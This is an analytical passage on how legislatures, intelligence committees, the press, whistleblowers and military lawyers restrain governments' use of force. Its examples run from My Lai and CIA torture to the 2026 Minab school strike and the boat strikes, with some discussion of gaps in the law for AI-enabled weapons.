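### How Congress can restrain presidents without winning votes

William Howell and Jon Pevehouse's *While Dangers Gather* (2007) compared American uses of force after 1945 with the strength of the president's party in Congress. Presidents who faced more opponents in Congress began fewer major military operations, presumably because they expected resistance. Howell and Pevehouse found no similar effect on small operations. Congress would therefore protect other countries less if AI let a president do with a small operation what once took an invasion.

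Douglas Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) found that once fighting had begun, hearings critical of a military operation and attempts to limit it were associated with a shorter operation, even when the attempts failed. Kriner argues that these challenges turn the public against the president and give the enemy a reason to hold out. Another possible explanation is that legislators are more likely to oppose wars that are going badly and would have ended soon anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this selection bias but can't remove it.

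Congress has often acted after American soldiers died. In October 1993, a battle in Mogadishu killed 18 American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis. Congress soon set a date to end funding for the mission. This spared Somalis further battles with American troops, but it also removed troops who had been protecting food deliveries.

Yemen is a better example of legislators acting for outsiders. From 2015 the United States supported a Saudi-led bombing campaign there, with few Americans at risk. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement, by 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. Trump vetoed the resolution, but his administration had already stopped refuelling Saudi coalition aircraft in November 2018 as pressure in Congress grew. Several senators turned against the Saudi government only after its agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in Virginia,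 although the bombing had by then killed thousands of Yemeni civilians.

### Parliaments with a veto

Some parliaments have a stronger legal position than Congress because their governments can't send troops abroad without a vote. Germany's parliament has had this power since a constitutional ruling in 1994 and has never refused a request. The veto may have little effect, or German governments may ask only for missions they know parliament will accept.

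Research on whether such vetoes prevent wars is mixed. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall found that European countries with stronger parliamentary war powers took less part in the 2003 Iraq war. In 2018, Wolfgang Wagner compared five interventions, from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State, and found little sign of a general effect. In most parliamentary systems the government has a majority, so a veto matters mainly when the government's own members rebel. Wagner and colleagues have found that support for military missions is usually strongest on the centre-right and weakest on the far left, which suggests that members' general views about force matter a good deal.

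In March 2003, Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops into northern Iraq, and the United States invaded from Kuwait instead. Such a veto can keep an allied country out of a war, but a dominant power could usually fight without that ally.

After the Syrian government's sarin attack in August 2013, Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. Members refused by 285 votes to 272, and Cameron dropped the plan although the vote didn't legally bind him. Two days later, President Obama announced that he would ask Congress before striking. Many British members remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons, and most of their constituents opposed an attack. Some members also feared that strikes would make things worse for Syrians, while supporters argued that doing nothing would invite more gas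 attacks. Both sides could claim to be acting for people outside Britain, so the vote is hard to count as a simple success or failure for those people.

In April 2018, however, Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first, and the operation was over in a night. Governments can easily ignore a custom of voting before military action when the action is short and secrecy seems important.

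Autocracies can also formally require legislative approval for war, so democracies differ mainly in that their legislators can safely vote no. Russia's constitution requires its upper house to approve the use of troops abroad, and its members did so unanimously in February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### What intelligence committees found out, and when

Legislators can't vote on an operation they don't know about. For the CIA's first roughly 25 years, a few senior members of Congress supervised it loosely, and some preferred not to know the details. In 1974 newspapers reported that the agency had worked against Chile's elected government and spied on Americans. The next year the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The Church Committee found at least eight plots to kill Fidel Castro and a scheme to poison Congo's prime minister, Patrice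 Lumumba. Reports of spying on Americans were the main reason for the investigation, but foreigners benefited from it too.

| What officials did | Began | Congress found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotted to kill foreign leaders | 1960 | 1975 | A presidential ban on assassination and permanent intelligence committees |
| Secretly sold arms to Iran | 1985 | 1986 | Public hearings, criminal trials and stricter reporting rules |
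| Tortured prisoners in CIA prisons | 2002 | 2006 (full committees) | A public report in 2014 and a 2015 law limiting interrogation methods |

The main reporting rules now concern *covert action*, meaning operations that influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve each operation in writing and normally tell the House and Senate intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only the *Gang of Eight*, who are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. These members can object to an operation but cannot veto it.

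A secret briefing may be of little use to the legislators who receive it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the eight, learned about a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice-president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't judge the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules prevented. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued. A legislator who was told about a new AI weapon and couldn't consult staff would probably find it at least as hard to judge.

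Presidents have also withheld notice altogether. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress found out ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Officials had also evaded Congress's control of spending by using some of the profits to arm rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off military aid to them.

The CIA first briefed the Senate committee's leaders on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, when it was already using them. It briefed the full committee four years later, a few hours before George W. Bush made the programme public. In 2009 the committee began a full investigation, prompted by news that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff went through more than six million pages. They found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom didn't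 meet its own standard for detention. They also found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress about what the torture achieved.

These prisoners were foreigners who could not vote in American elections, yet senators spent five years documenting what Americans had done to them, despite strong resistance from the CIA. John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, defended the report's publication on moral grounds. Much of the report is about whether torture produced intelligence useful to American security, but the law that followed protects foreign prisoners whether or not torture works. The legislatures of China and present-day Russia have published nothing comparable about their countries' secret services. However, the report came out about seven years after the CIA last used the methods, and prosecutors charged no CIA officer with mistreating these prisoners.

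### Gaps in the law for AI weapons

Patell and Guest (2026) examine these laws in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival. They are especially concerned about a *first strike*, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. AI might make such an attack possible without nuclear weapons.

Several bills would have replaced the War Powers Resolution with a duty to consult Congress. One, from 2014, applied to a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike might involve no human soldiers and end in much less than a week. Ordinary aircraft can already complete an operation that quickly. In June 2025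 American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites in a single night, and the Senate later voted 53 to 47 against requiring approval for further strikes (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

Congress might not know that a weapon exists. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through special access programs, which have stricter secrecy rules than other classified work. For a "waived" program, the secretary of defence can leave information out of the usual reports and share it with only a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees.

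The rules on covert action have similar gaps. If a president gives no notice in advance, the law requires notice only "in a timely fashion", and presidents and Congress have long disagreed about what that means. When only the Gang of Eight know about an operation, the president can keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days by stating that extraordinary circumstances still apply. Patell and Guest conclude that such exceptions could let a president keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

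They suggest replacing "timely" with a fixed deadline and ending the extension beyond 180 days. The committees on the armed services and foreign affairs would also receive notice when a covert action might amount to a use of force. Weapons derived from AI could no longer receive waived status, and the Pentagon would declare that it will use them only in response to aggression. The president would have to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. More ambitious versions would give Congress a larger say in whether to start a war.

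Patell and Guest discuss three war powers bills, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, none of which Congress passed. They suspect this was partly because presidents and Congress have conflicting interests, and they expect narrow bills to have a better chance than ambitious ones. New secrecy rules for AI weapons could alert rivals that such weapons were coming and speed up an arms race. A duty to consult Congress would still let a president go ahead over its objections.

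A better definition would depend on what an attack does to its victims. A president would then need authorisation to black out a foreign city, even if software could do it in minutes with no American in danger. The rule would need an exception for repelling an attack, and presidents would surely stretch it. Congress would also have to find out that someone had broken the rule, and journalists were the first to tell the public about Chile, the Iranian arms sales and the destroyed videotapes.

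## Press exposure and whistleblowing

A news report can restrain a government only if someone witnesses an abuse and tells an outsider, and a journalist publishes the evidence. Enough voters, legislators or allies must then object for the government to change what it does.

### Four exposures since 1968

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A helicopter pilot reported the killings that day, but officers covered them up and the army announced a victory over enemy fighters. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, waited until he was home and wrote to about 30 politicians and officials in March 1969. The army investigated and charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder. The public learned about the massacre only that November, when the reporter Seymour Hersh published the story and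 a newspaper printed photographs that an army photographer had taken with his own camera.

The army charged more than 20 men over the killings or the cover-up, but convicted only Calley. In a poll, 79 percent of respondents disapproved of the verdict. President Nixon quickly had Calley moved from prison to house arrest, and Calley was free after about three and a half years. The army later improved its training in the laws of war.

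In late 2003, American guards at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq beat and sexually humiliated prisoners and photographed the abuse. Joseph Darby, a soldier in the same unit, gave army investigators a disc of the pictures in January 2004. The army announced an investigation in a short statement that few people noticed. The scandal began in late April, when CBS broadcast the photographs after delaying for two weeks at the Pentagon's request. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then named Darby at a televised hearing, and Darby could not safely return to his home town.

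Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers. A brigadier general lost her rank, but no senior official stood trial, although Rumsfeld had approved harsh interrogation methods for Guantánamo that later spread to Iraq. The scandal helped persuade Congress to ban cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005. In 2024 an American jury ordered CACI, a company that had supplied interrogators, to pay $42 million to three Iraqi former prisoners.

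Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about secret surveillance programmes in 2013. One had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since 2001. Prosecutors charged Snowden within weeks, and he has lived in Russia since. The government punished nobody for running the programme, but Congress ended it in 2015. Presidential orders gave foreigners weaker protection. President Obama also promised to stop monitoring the leaders of friendly countries, after reports that the NSA had targeted the German chancellor's phone.

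On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The country's top general called it a "righteous strike". Twelve days after the attack, The New York Times used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver the drone had followed was an aid worker who had loaded water containers into his car. The Pentagon admitted its mistake the following week but disciplined nobody.

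Later that year the newspaper published Pentagon records of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, many of which it had obtained by suing. The Pentagon responded in 2022 with a plan to reduce civilian deaths and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023.

| Abuse | Time until publication | Punishment for the abuse | What happened to the source | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
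| My Lai | 20 months | One lieutenant convicted | Ridenhour became a journalist | Better training in the laws of war |
| Abu Ghraib | About 6 months | 11 soldiers convicted | Darby had to move | A ban on cruel treatment |
| Bulk collection of phone records | About 12 years | None | Prosecutors charged Snowden | An end to the programme |
| Kabul drone strike | 12 days | None | Reporters relied mainly on footage and witnesses | A civilian protection centre, later gutted |

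The 2022 plan probably offered foreign civilians the most, since it was meant to prevent mistaken strikes. But the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon forced him out, says the department kept a few people so it could claim to be following the law.

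### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Both boys and girls studied there, though early reports called it a girls' school. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iran has given higher totals.

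Iran blamed the United States, and Donald Trump suggested that Iran had carried out the strike. Reuters (2026) was the first to report that the strike was probably American. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes.

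The school building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. An American analyst identified it as a school as early as 2019, yet the people who chose targets didn't know. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders, in a hurry to provide targets, also bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on such old information showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

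The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software made by Palantir, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. But according to sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over many years. On this account, human analysts missed the school's new walls and public information about the school, which AI might have caught. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had played a part.

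AI could have contributed to the school strike in Minab without choosing the target. Software that prepares strikes in minutes leaves people less time to check each target, and outdated data can then cause more deaths. The evidence doesn't show whether this happened, only that people made the original mistake and that others had chances to correct it.

An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the command withheld it. In June senators tried to block Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report (Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026)). In a letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", then conceded in July that an American mistake was possible. In October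 the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Fear of voters gives leaders a reason to avoid killing civilians, but also to hide such deaths until after an election.

The Pentagon had admitted the Kabul mistake in less than three weeks. Part of the difference may be that reporters in Kabul could visit the site and interview the family. Iran kept most foreign journalists out, shut down the internet and reportedly detained people who tried to contact foreign media. Its government used the dead children for propaganda but did not publish a list of their names for months. Another country's press can find it harder to protect people who live under an autocracy, because their government obstructs the reporting.

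Bryant says the staff cuts stopped work on updating the Pentagon's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. The building had already been misidentified for years by then, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. A fully staffed centre might have caught the error, although one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the centre anyway.

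### Secrecy, leak prosecutions and press access

Classification can hide mistakes as well as military plans. The army classified its main report on Abu Ghraib as secret, and the public read it only because someone leaked it. Cohen reports that after Minab, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators. That kept the information from Congress and from commanders who were still bombing Iran and could have used it to avoid another mistake.

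American whistleblower laws protect most civilian government employees who tell the press about wrongdoing, if the information isn't classified or otherwise restricted by law. Soldiers and intelligence officers with classified evidence are protected only if they take it to approved recipients, such as inspectors general and members of Congress. If they give it to a reporter, prosecutors can charge them under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant can't win by showing that the leak exposed a crime.

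Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about drone killings. Some concerned an operation in Afghanistan. During one five-month period of that operation, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. In July 2021, a month before the Kabul strike, a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison.

Australia treated David McBride, a military lawyer, in much the same way. He gave secret documents to the national broadcaster, which used them in 2017 to report on unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. An official inquiry later found credible evidence that the soldiers had murdered 39 people. McBride pleaded guilty after a judge rejected his argument that his duty to the public could outweigh his orders, and in 2024 he was sentenced to five years and eight months. No court had yet convicted a soldier over the killings.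 McBride's own complaint was partly that commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively, so a leak can expose wrongdoing that wasn't the leaker's main target.

Governments have reason to punish some leaks. A leaker may misunderstand a document or endanger an informant, and Snowden took many files about ordinary foreign spying. But a public-interest defence wouldn't excuse every leak. Canada allows a limited defence, under which a judge weighs the benefit of disclosure against the damage and normally expects the leaker to have tried official channels first.

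Journalists without leaked documents depend heavily on officials. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that news coverage tends to reflect the range of opinion among powerful politicians, so a policy that both parties support gets little criticism. Officials can also persuade editors to delay a story. After the Bush administration said that a story about warrantless surveillance would harm national security, the New York Times held it for more than a year, until December 2005, by which time George W. Bush had won re-election.

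In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters they could lose their building passes for seeking information it had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly every major news organisation, including Fox News, rejected the rules and gave up its passes. The New York Times sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy were unconstitutional. The Pentagon then closed the press area and required escorts for reporters. In April Friedman ruled that the Pentagon was violating his order, and the government appealed.

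These restrictions make it harder to meet officials and check routine claims, but they didn't stop the Minab story. Reuters, The New York Times and CNN had all given up their Pentagon passes months earlier and still found officials willing to talk. Threats to those officials probably endanger this kind of reporting more than the loss of Pentagon access does.

### How news of civilian deaths changes opinion

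In four survey experiments published in 2019, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies tested how people in the United States and Britain reacted to foreign civilian deaths. Support for military action was consistently lower when more civilians died. The effect was moderate, and the victims' religion made little difference to it. As in the experiments on nuclear strikes, a government could keep much of its support while killing many civilians.

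The victims' nationality may matter more when the United States isn't fighting. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) combined a survey of 2,020 Americans about the war in Ukraine with four experiments. News of civilian deaths increased support for American involvement, partly by increasing empathy, when the victims came from an allied country but not when they came from an adversary. This is discouraging for people in a country like Iran, although the study concerned helping in someone else's war, and people may feel more responsible for civilians their own army kills.

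Attention also fades. About 29 percent of respondents in the first wave of the survey named civilian casualties as the aspect of the Ukraine war they heard about most, compared with 18 percent in the last wave. A government that delays a report for eight months may therefore face a much weaker reaction than one that publishes it in the first week.

### Whether exposure prevents abuse

Photographs of an atrocity show who committed it, but rarely who approved the policy behind it. This may be why My Lai and Abu Ghraib led mainly to the punishment of low-ranking soldiers. Snowden's documents described a policy, and Congress changed it without punishing anyone. Similarly, after The Washington Post reported in November 2005 that the CIA was holding prisoners in secret jails in eastern Europe, the agency closed the jails, and in 2006 President Bush moved 14 prisoners to Guantánamo. Foreign prisoners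 benefited from that story, but several had already spent years in secret detention.

Officials who fear exposure may also get rid of the evidence instead of stopping the abuse. The CIA destroyed its interrogation videotapes a week after the story about the secret jails. After Minab, the military didn't order the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. Cohen's sources said commanders feared a repeat of 2025, when the press obtained a review contradicting Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The head of the agency that wrote that review later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation into Minab was meant to replace the review.

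Abuses that exposure prevented are harder to identify because they never happened. In 2012, Matthew Krain compared genocides and other mass political killings between 1976 and 2008 and found that the killing tended to become less severe after criticism from Amnesty International, Western media or the UN human rights commission. Most of the governments responsible were not democracies, so publicity can restrain autocrats too. But Krain argued that publicity works partly because killers fear pressure from other states. A dominant power would have little reason to fear that pressure.

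### What became known of Russian abuses

Russia's partly free press helped make the first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996, unpopular. Independent television broadcast the destruction of the Chechen capital, Grozny. Boris Yeltsin agreed to a ceasefire weeks before the 1996 presidential election, but fighting resumed soon after he won.

The government controlled reporters much more tightly in the second war, which began in 1999. Human rights groups still learned a great deal by interviewing survivors. They documented how Russian police killed at least 56 people in Novye Aldi, a suburb of Grozny, in February 2000. No Russian court convicted anyone for the massacre, though one convicted Colonel Yuri Budanov of murdering a young Chechen woman. Anna Politkovskaya, the best-known Russian reporter on the war, was murdered in 2006, and the Chechen human rights investigator Natalya Estemirova was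 murdered in 2009. The victims in Chechnya had little protection even though they were Russian citizens.

The world learned about the killings in Bucha, near Kyiv, much faster than it had learned about My Lai. Russian troops left at the end of March 2022, and within days journalists were photographing bodies in the streets. Satellite images showed that some of the bodies had been there while Russia held the town. Reporters later used phone records and intercepted calls to identify one of the units responsible. The evidence came mostly from Ukrainians, foreign reporters and satellites, so exposing the killings did not require a free press in Russia.

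But publication had little effect on the Russian government. It denied the killings, and Vladimir Putin gave an honorary title to a brigade that Ukraine accused of taking part in them. A law passed that March allowed up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin received eight and a half years for talking about Bucha on YouTube.

People outside a country can often establish what its army destroyed, but they need insiders to explain why. Satellite images could show that the building in Minab was a school. Only Americans with access to secret information could reveal that an analyst had noticed this in 2019 and that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. These insiders risked their careers and possibly prosecution, but American newspapers could print what they said, and senators could use it to demand answers.

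## Military professionals and legal advisers

The officers who plan an unlawful attack and the lawyers who advise them know about it beforehand, so they can object in time to prevent it. Journalists and judges usually learn about it after it has killed people. Whether these officers and lawyers protect outsiders depends mostly on whether they care about them and whether anyone has to listen to their objections.

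### The duty to refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. A soldier who refuses an order can go to prison if a court-martial decides the order was lawful. The exception is a *manifestly unlawful order*, one that a person of ordinary sense would know was illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Soldiers must refuse these orders, and can't use them as a defence if they obey. Lieutenant Calley said his captain had ordered the killings at My Lai, but military judges ruled that this wouldn't have excused him even if it were true.

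Israel's courts developed a similar rule after October 1956, when border police shot nearly 50 Arab citizens of Israel who were returning to the village of Kafr Qasim, unaware of a new curfew. A battalion commander had ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke the curfew. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a "black flag". In neighbouring villages, officers with the same order let people go home, so the villagers' lives depended on which officer they met.

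The duty to refuse covers how soldiers fight, but not whether their country should be at war. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal, and a military judge wouldn't let him argue this at his court-martial. The duty is also of little use when soldiers don't know the relevant facts. A pilot who receives a set of coordinates may not know whether the target is a barracks or a school.

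### How lawyers review a planned strike

Military lawyers, called *judge advocates* in the American forces, can ask about those facts before anyone fires. In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to bomb a house that an enemy unit uses to control its drones, and there is a bakery next door.

| Step | What the planners do | What the lawyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Confirm that the unit uses the house, and check lists of protected sites | Says whether the evidence makes it a lawful target |
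| Estimate civilian harm | Calculate that a large bomb at noon would kill about 14 people in the bakery | Questions the assumptions |
| Weigh proportionality | Judge whether 14 deaths would be excessive compared with the military benefit | Gives an opinion |
| Take precautions | Choose a smaller bomb at 3 a.m., which cuts the estimate to two deaths | Suggests safer options |
| Approve | The commander decides, or passes a high estimate to someone more senior | Advises for or against |

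In the American military, a commander decides whether to strike, and the lawyer only advises. In practice a lawyer can often stop a strike, because a commander who ignores written legal advice is personally at risk if civilians die. Some commanders also require a lawyer's agreement.

Formal vetoes exist mainly between allies. In some coalition air campaigns, each country has had a "red card" officer who could withdraw that country's aircraft from a mission. A dominant power could do without its allies' aircraft, so this veto might not stop it.

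Sending a decision to someone more senior doesn't guarantee restraint. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 of these strikes, and The New York Times reported that he approved them all.

### Evidence that training and lawyers restrain soldiers

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, interviewed American military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She concluded in 2010 that lawyers are most effective when they work closely with the troops, believe in the rules, answer to a separate legal hierarchy and can influence rewards or punishments. Her evidence came largely from lawyers describing their own work, so it may overstate their influence. Maurer argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (2025) that lawyers in tactical units can't act as bulwarks against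 misuse of the military. The two views are compatible if lawyers can restrain a unit's commander whose superiors want the law followed, but can't restrain the superiors.

Training may also change what officers want to do. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) describes surveys in which 1,126 American army officer trainees, either starting or finishing their training, said whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. Trainees just starting were ambivalent or put their unit first. Shorter or part-time programmes barely changed this, but cadets finishing four years at West Point, the army's academy, put civilians first. Most voters in the experiments on bombing Iran showed the opposite priority.

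Civilian university students showed no similar change, so ageing or getting a degree probably doesn't explain the result. But cadets who disliked West Point's values may have left before the final survey. Most army officers also come from the shorter programmes, and Bell's *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (2022) warns that learning to put civilians ahead of comrades may take intensive training.

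Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more than other officers did, but didn't report the same for other rules. Units whose leaders stressed protecting civilians also gave civilians higher priority. However, the same veterans rated both the leader and the unit, so those who were proud of their unit may have rated both highly. The survey didn't measure how many civilians the units killed.

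Officers' restraint depends partly on politics. *The moral foundations of restraint* (Bell, Gift and Monten, 2022) found that Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave civilian protection more weight than Republican-leaning cadets did. *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (Lin-Greenberg, 2021), which reports an experiment with American officers, found that public opposition made them less likely to recommend force. Voters can therefore influence a president through officers' advice as well as elections, but only if they know about a war and oppose it.

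Officers can be more restrained than the public, at least about domestic deployments. In *Polarization versus professionalism*, nearly 75 percent of mid-career American officers opposed deploying the military in hypothetical cases of domestic unrest, which the public widely supported. A belief that soldiers should stay out of domestic politics does not protect foreigners as it protects citizens.

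### When lawyers make killing easier

David Kennedy argued in *Of War and Law* (2006) that law can also make violence easier. A commander who hears that an attack is legal may stop asking whether it is right, and everyone involved can feel that someone else is responsible. Craig Jones, who interviewed American and Israeli military lawyers for *The War Lawyers* (2020), found that the lawyers help make strikes possible as well as limit them.

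The bakery example fits both views. The lawyer's suggestions might save 12 people by persuading the commander to attack at night. But if the commander would otherwise have cancelled the strike, the same suggestions lead to two deaths. So the effect of legal advice depends on what commanders would do without it, which interviews and surveys can't measure well.

The American torture debate also supports both views. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, advised that physical pain was torture only if it was as severe as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. It also approved waterboarding for Abu Zubaydah. CIA officials had wanted legal protection before they went ahead, and the lawyers provided it. That October a military lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, judged harsh methods lawful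 at Guantánamo, though she recommended further review.

Lawyers for all four military services raised serious concerns in November, but Rumsfeld approved most of the Guantánamo methods anyway. Alberto Mora, the navy's senior civilian lawyer, then threatened to put in writing that the methods could amount to torture. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval in January 2003 and ordered a review. The services' top military lawyers objected again during the review, warning that interrogators could face prosecution and that enemies might mistreat captured Americans in return. The Office of Legal Counsel overruled the lawyers. In April Rumsfeld approved 24 methods, fewer than the review had recommended.

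The objectors therefore won a pause and some limits for foreign prisoners more than a year before the public saw the Abu Ghraib photographs. But they had no authority over the CIA, and their legal advice counted for less than an opinion from the Justice Department.

### The dismissals of February 2025

In 2004 Congress barred Pentagon officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. Some reports say he also fired the navy's top lawyer, but according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), that officer had already left and an acting replacement stayed on.

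Hegseth said the dismissed lawyers weren't "well-suited" to their jobs, the Associated Press reported. According to *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and weren't "roadblocks to anything". Senator Mazie Hirono and colleagues wrote that the dismissals appeared to violate the ban on interference with legal advice. The ban protects the advice more clearly than the adviser's job, so it is fairly weak if a government can replace anyone whose advice it dislikes.

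The dismissals may have had little to do with the laws of war. ABC 17 News reported that, a week before Berger lost his job, a right-wing social media account had accused him of breaking Hegseth's policies against diversity programmes. The army denied the accusation. But Hegseth had criticised military lawyers for years, and The Independent later described him as reducing their influence, or cutting them out of decisions, during the strikes on alleged drug boats.

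Hegseth could reply that the president, unlike the lawyers, was elected. Generals who blocked every policy they disliked would also be a danger to democracy. These are good reasons to let a president choose among lawful policies, but they don't justify removing people for saying a policy is unlawful.

### The boat strikes

The campaign that the administration says doesn't count as hostilities had killed at least 248 people by 5 December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) cites The Hill's count of at least 74 strikes. The pace has slowed. CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* (2026) reported 70 strikes and at least 235 deaths by 4 October. In both CBS News reports, the military gave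 no evidence that the latest boat was carrying drugs.

The Office of Legal Counsel gave the legal justification for the strikes in a classified opinion. According to press reports from late 2025, the opinion concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and that the boats are military targets because the cartels use drug money to pay for violence. It also reportedly concluded that Americans who carry out the strikes shouldn't face prosecution.

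Most outside experts in the laws of war reject this reasoning. An armed conflict with a group requires sustained fighting between organised forces, and smuggling cocaine doesn't meet that definition. Outside an armed conflict, a government may normally kill a suspect only to stop an imminent threat to life. The US Coast Guard has long stopped smuggling boats and arrested their crews. After a strike in October 2025, the United States sent two survivors home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of prosecuting them. Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence.

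The usual review of a strike can't correct a mistake about whether there is a war. If there is no war, officers could correctly identify a smuggler's boat, check that no bystanders are near it and still commit murder by striking it. A lawyer who reviews an individual strike has little power to reopen the question of whether there is a war once the Justice Department has answered it.

NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, warned in August 2025 that the planned strikes could be unlawful killings, and that more senior officials overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised concerns. Southern Command's leader, Admiral Alvin Holsey, announced in October that he would retire after less than a year in the job. He had reportedly questioned the strikes, though he didn't publicly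 give that as his reason for leaving. If the NBC report is right, the February dismissals hadn't frightened every lawyer into silence, but his objection still failed.

The first attack, on 2 September, also tested the duty to refuse illegal orders. Two men survived the first missile and clung to the wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley then ordered another strike, which killed them. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. In 1921, German judges convicted two submarine officers for their part in firing on the lifeboats of a hospital ship.

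Bradley, who reportedly consulted a military lawyer, told legislators that the survivors could have continued smuggling. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes". ABA Journal's *Used, abused, sidelined* reports that retired military lawyers formed the Former JAGs Working Group after the February dismissals. The group said that the reported orders would be war crimes, murder or both. Whoever launched the missile obeyed the order in a situation very close to the manual's example.

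Inquisitr reports that Ecuadorian fishermen who survived an attack have sued the administration, as have relatives of two Trinidadians killed in another strike. Both groups face the same obstacles that the Jaber family could not overcome.

### The dispute over illegal orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence agencies, told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. They stated the law correctly. Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH".

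Hegseth threatened to court-martial one of the six legislators, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. Kelly sued in January 2026 after Hegseth threatened to demote him and cut his pension, according to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026). In February a grand jury refused to indict the six, and Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked Kelly's punishment. Hegseth said he would appeal.

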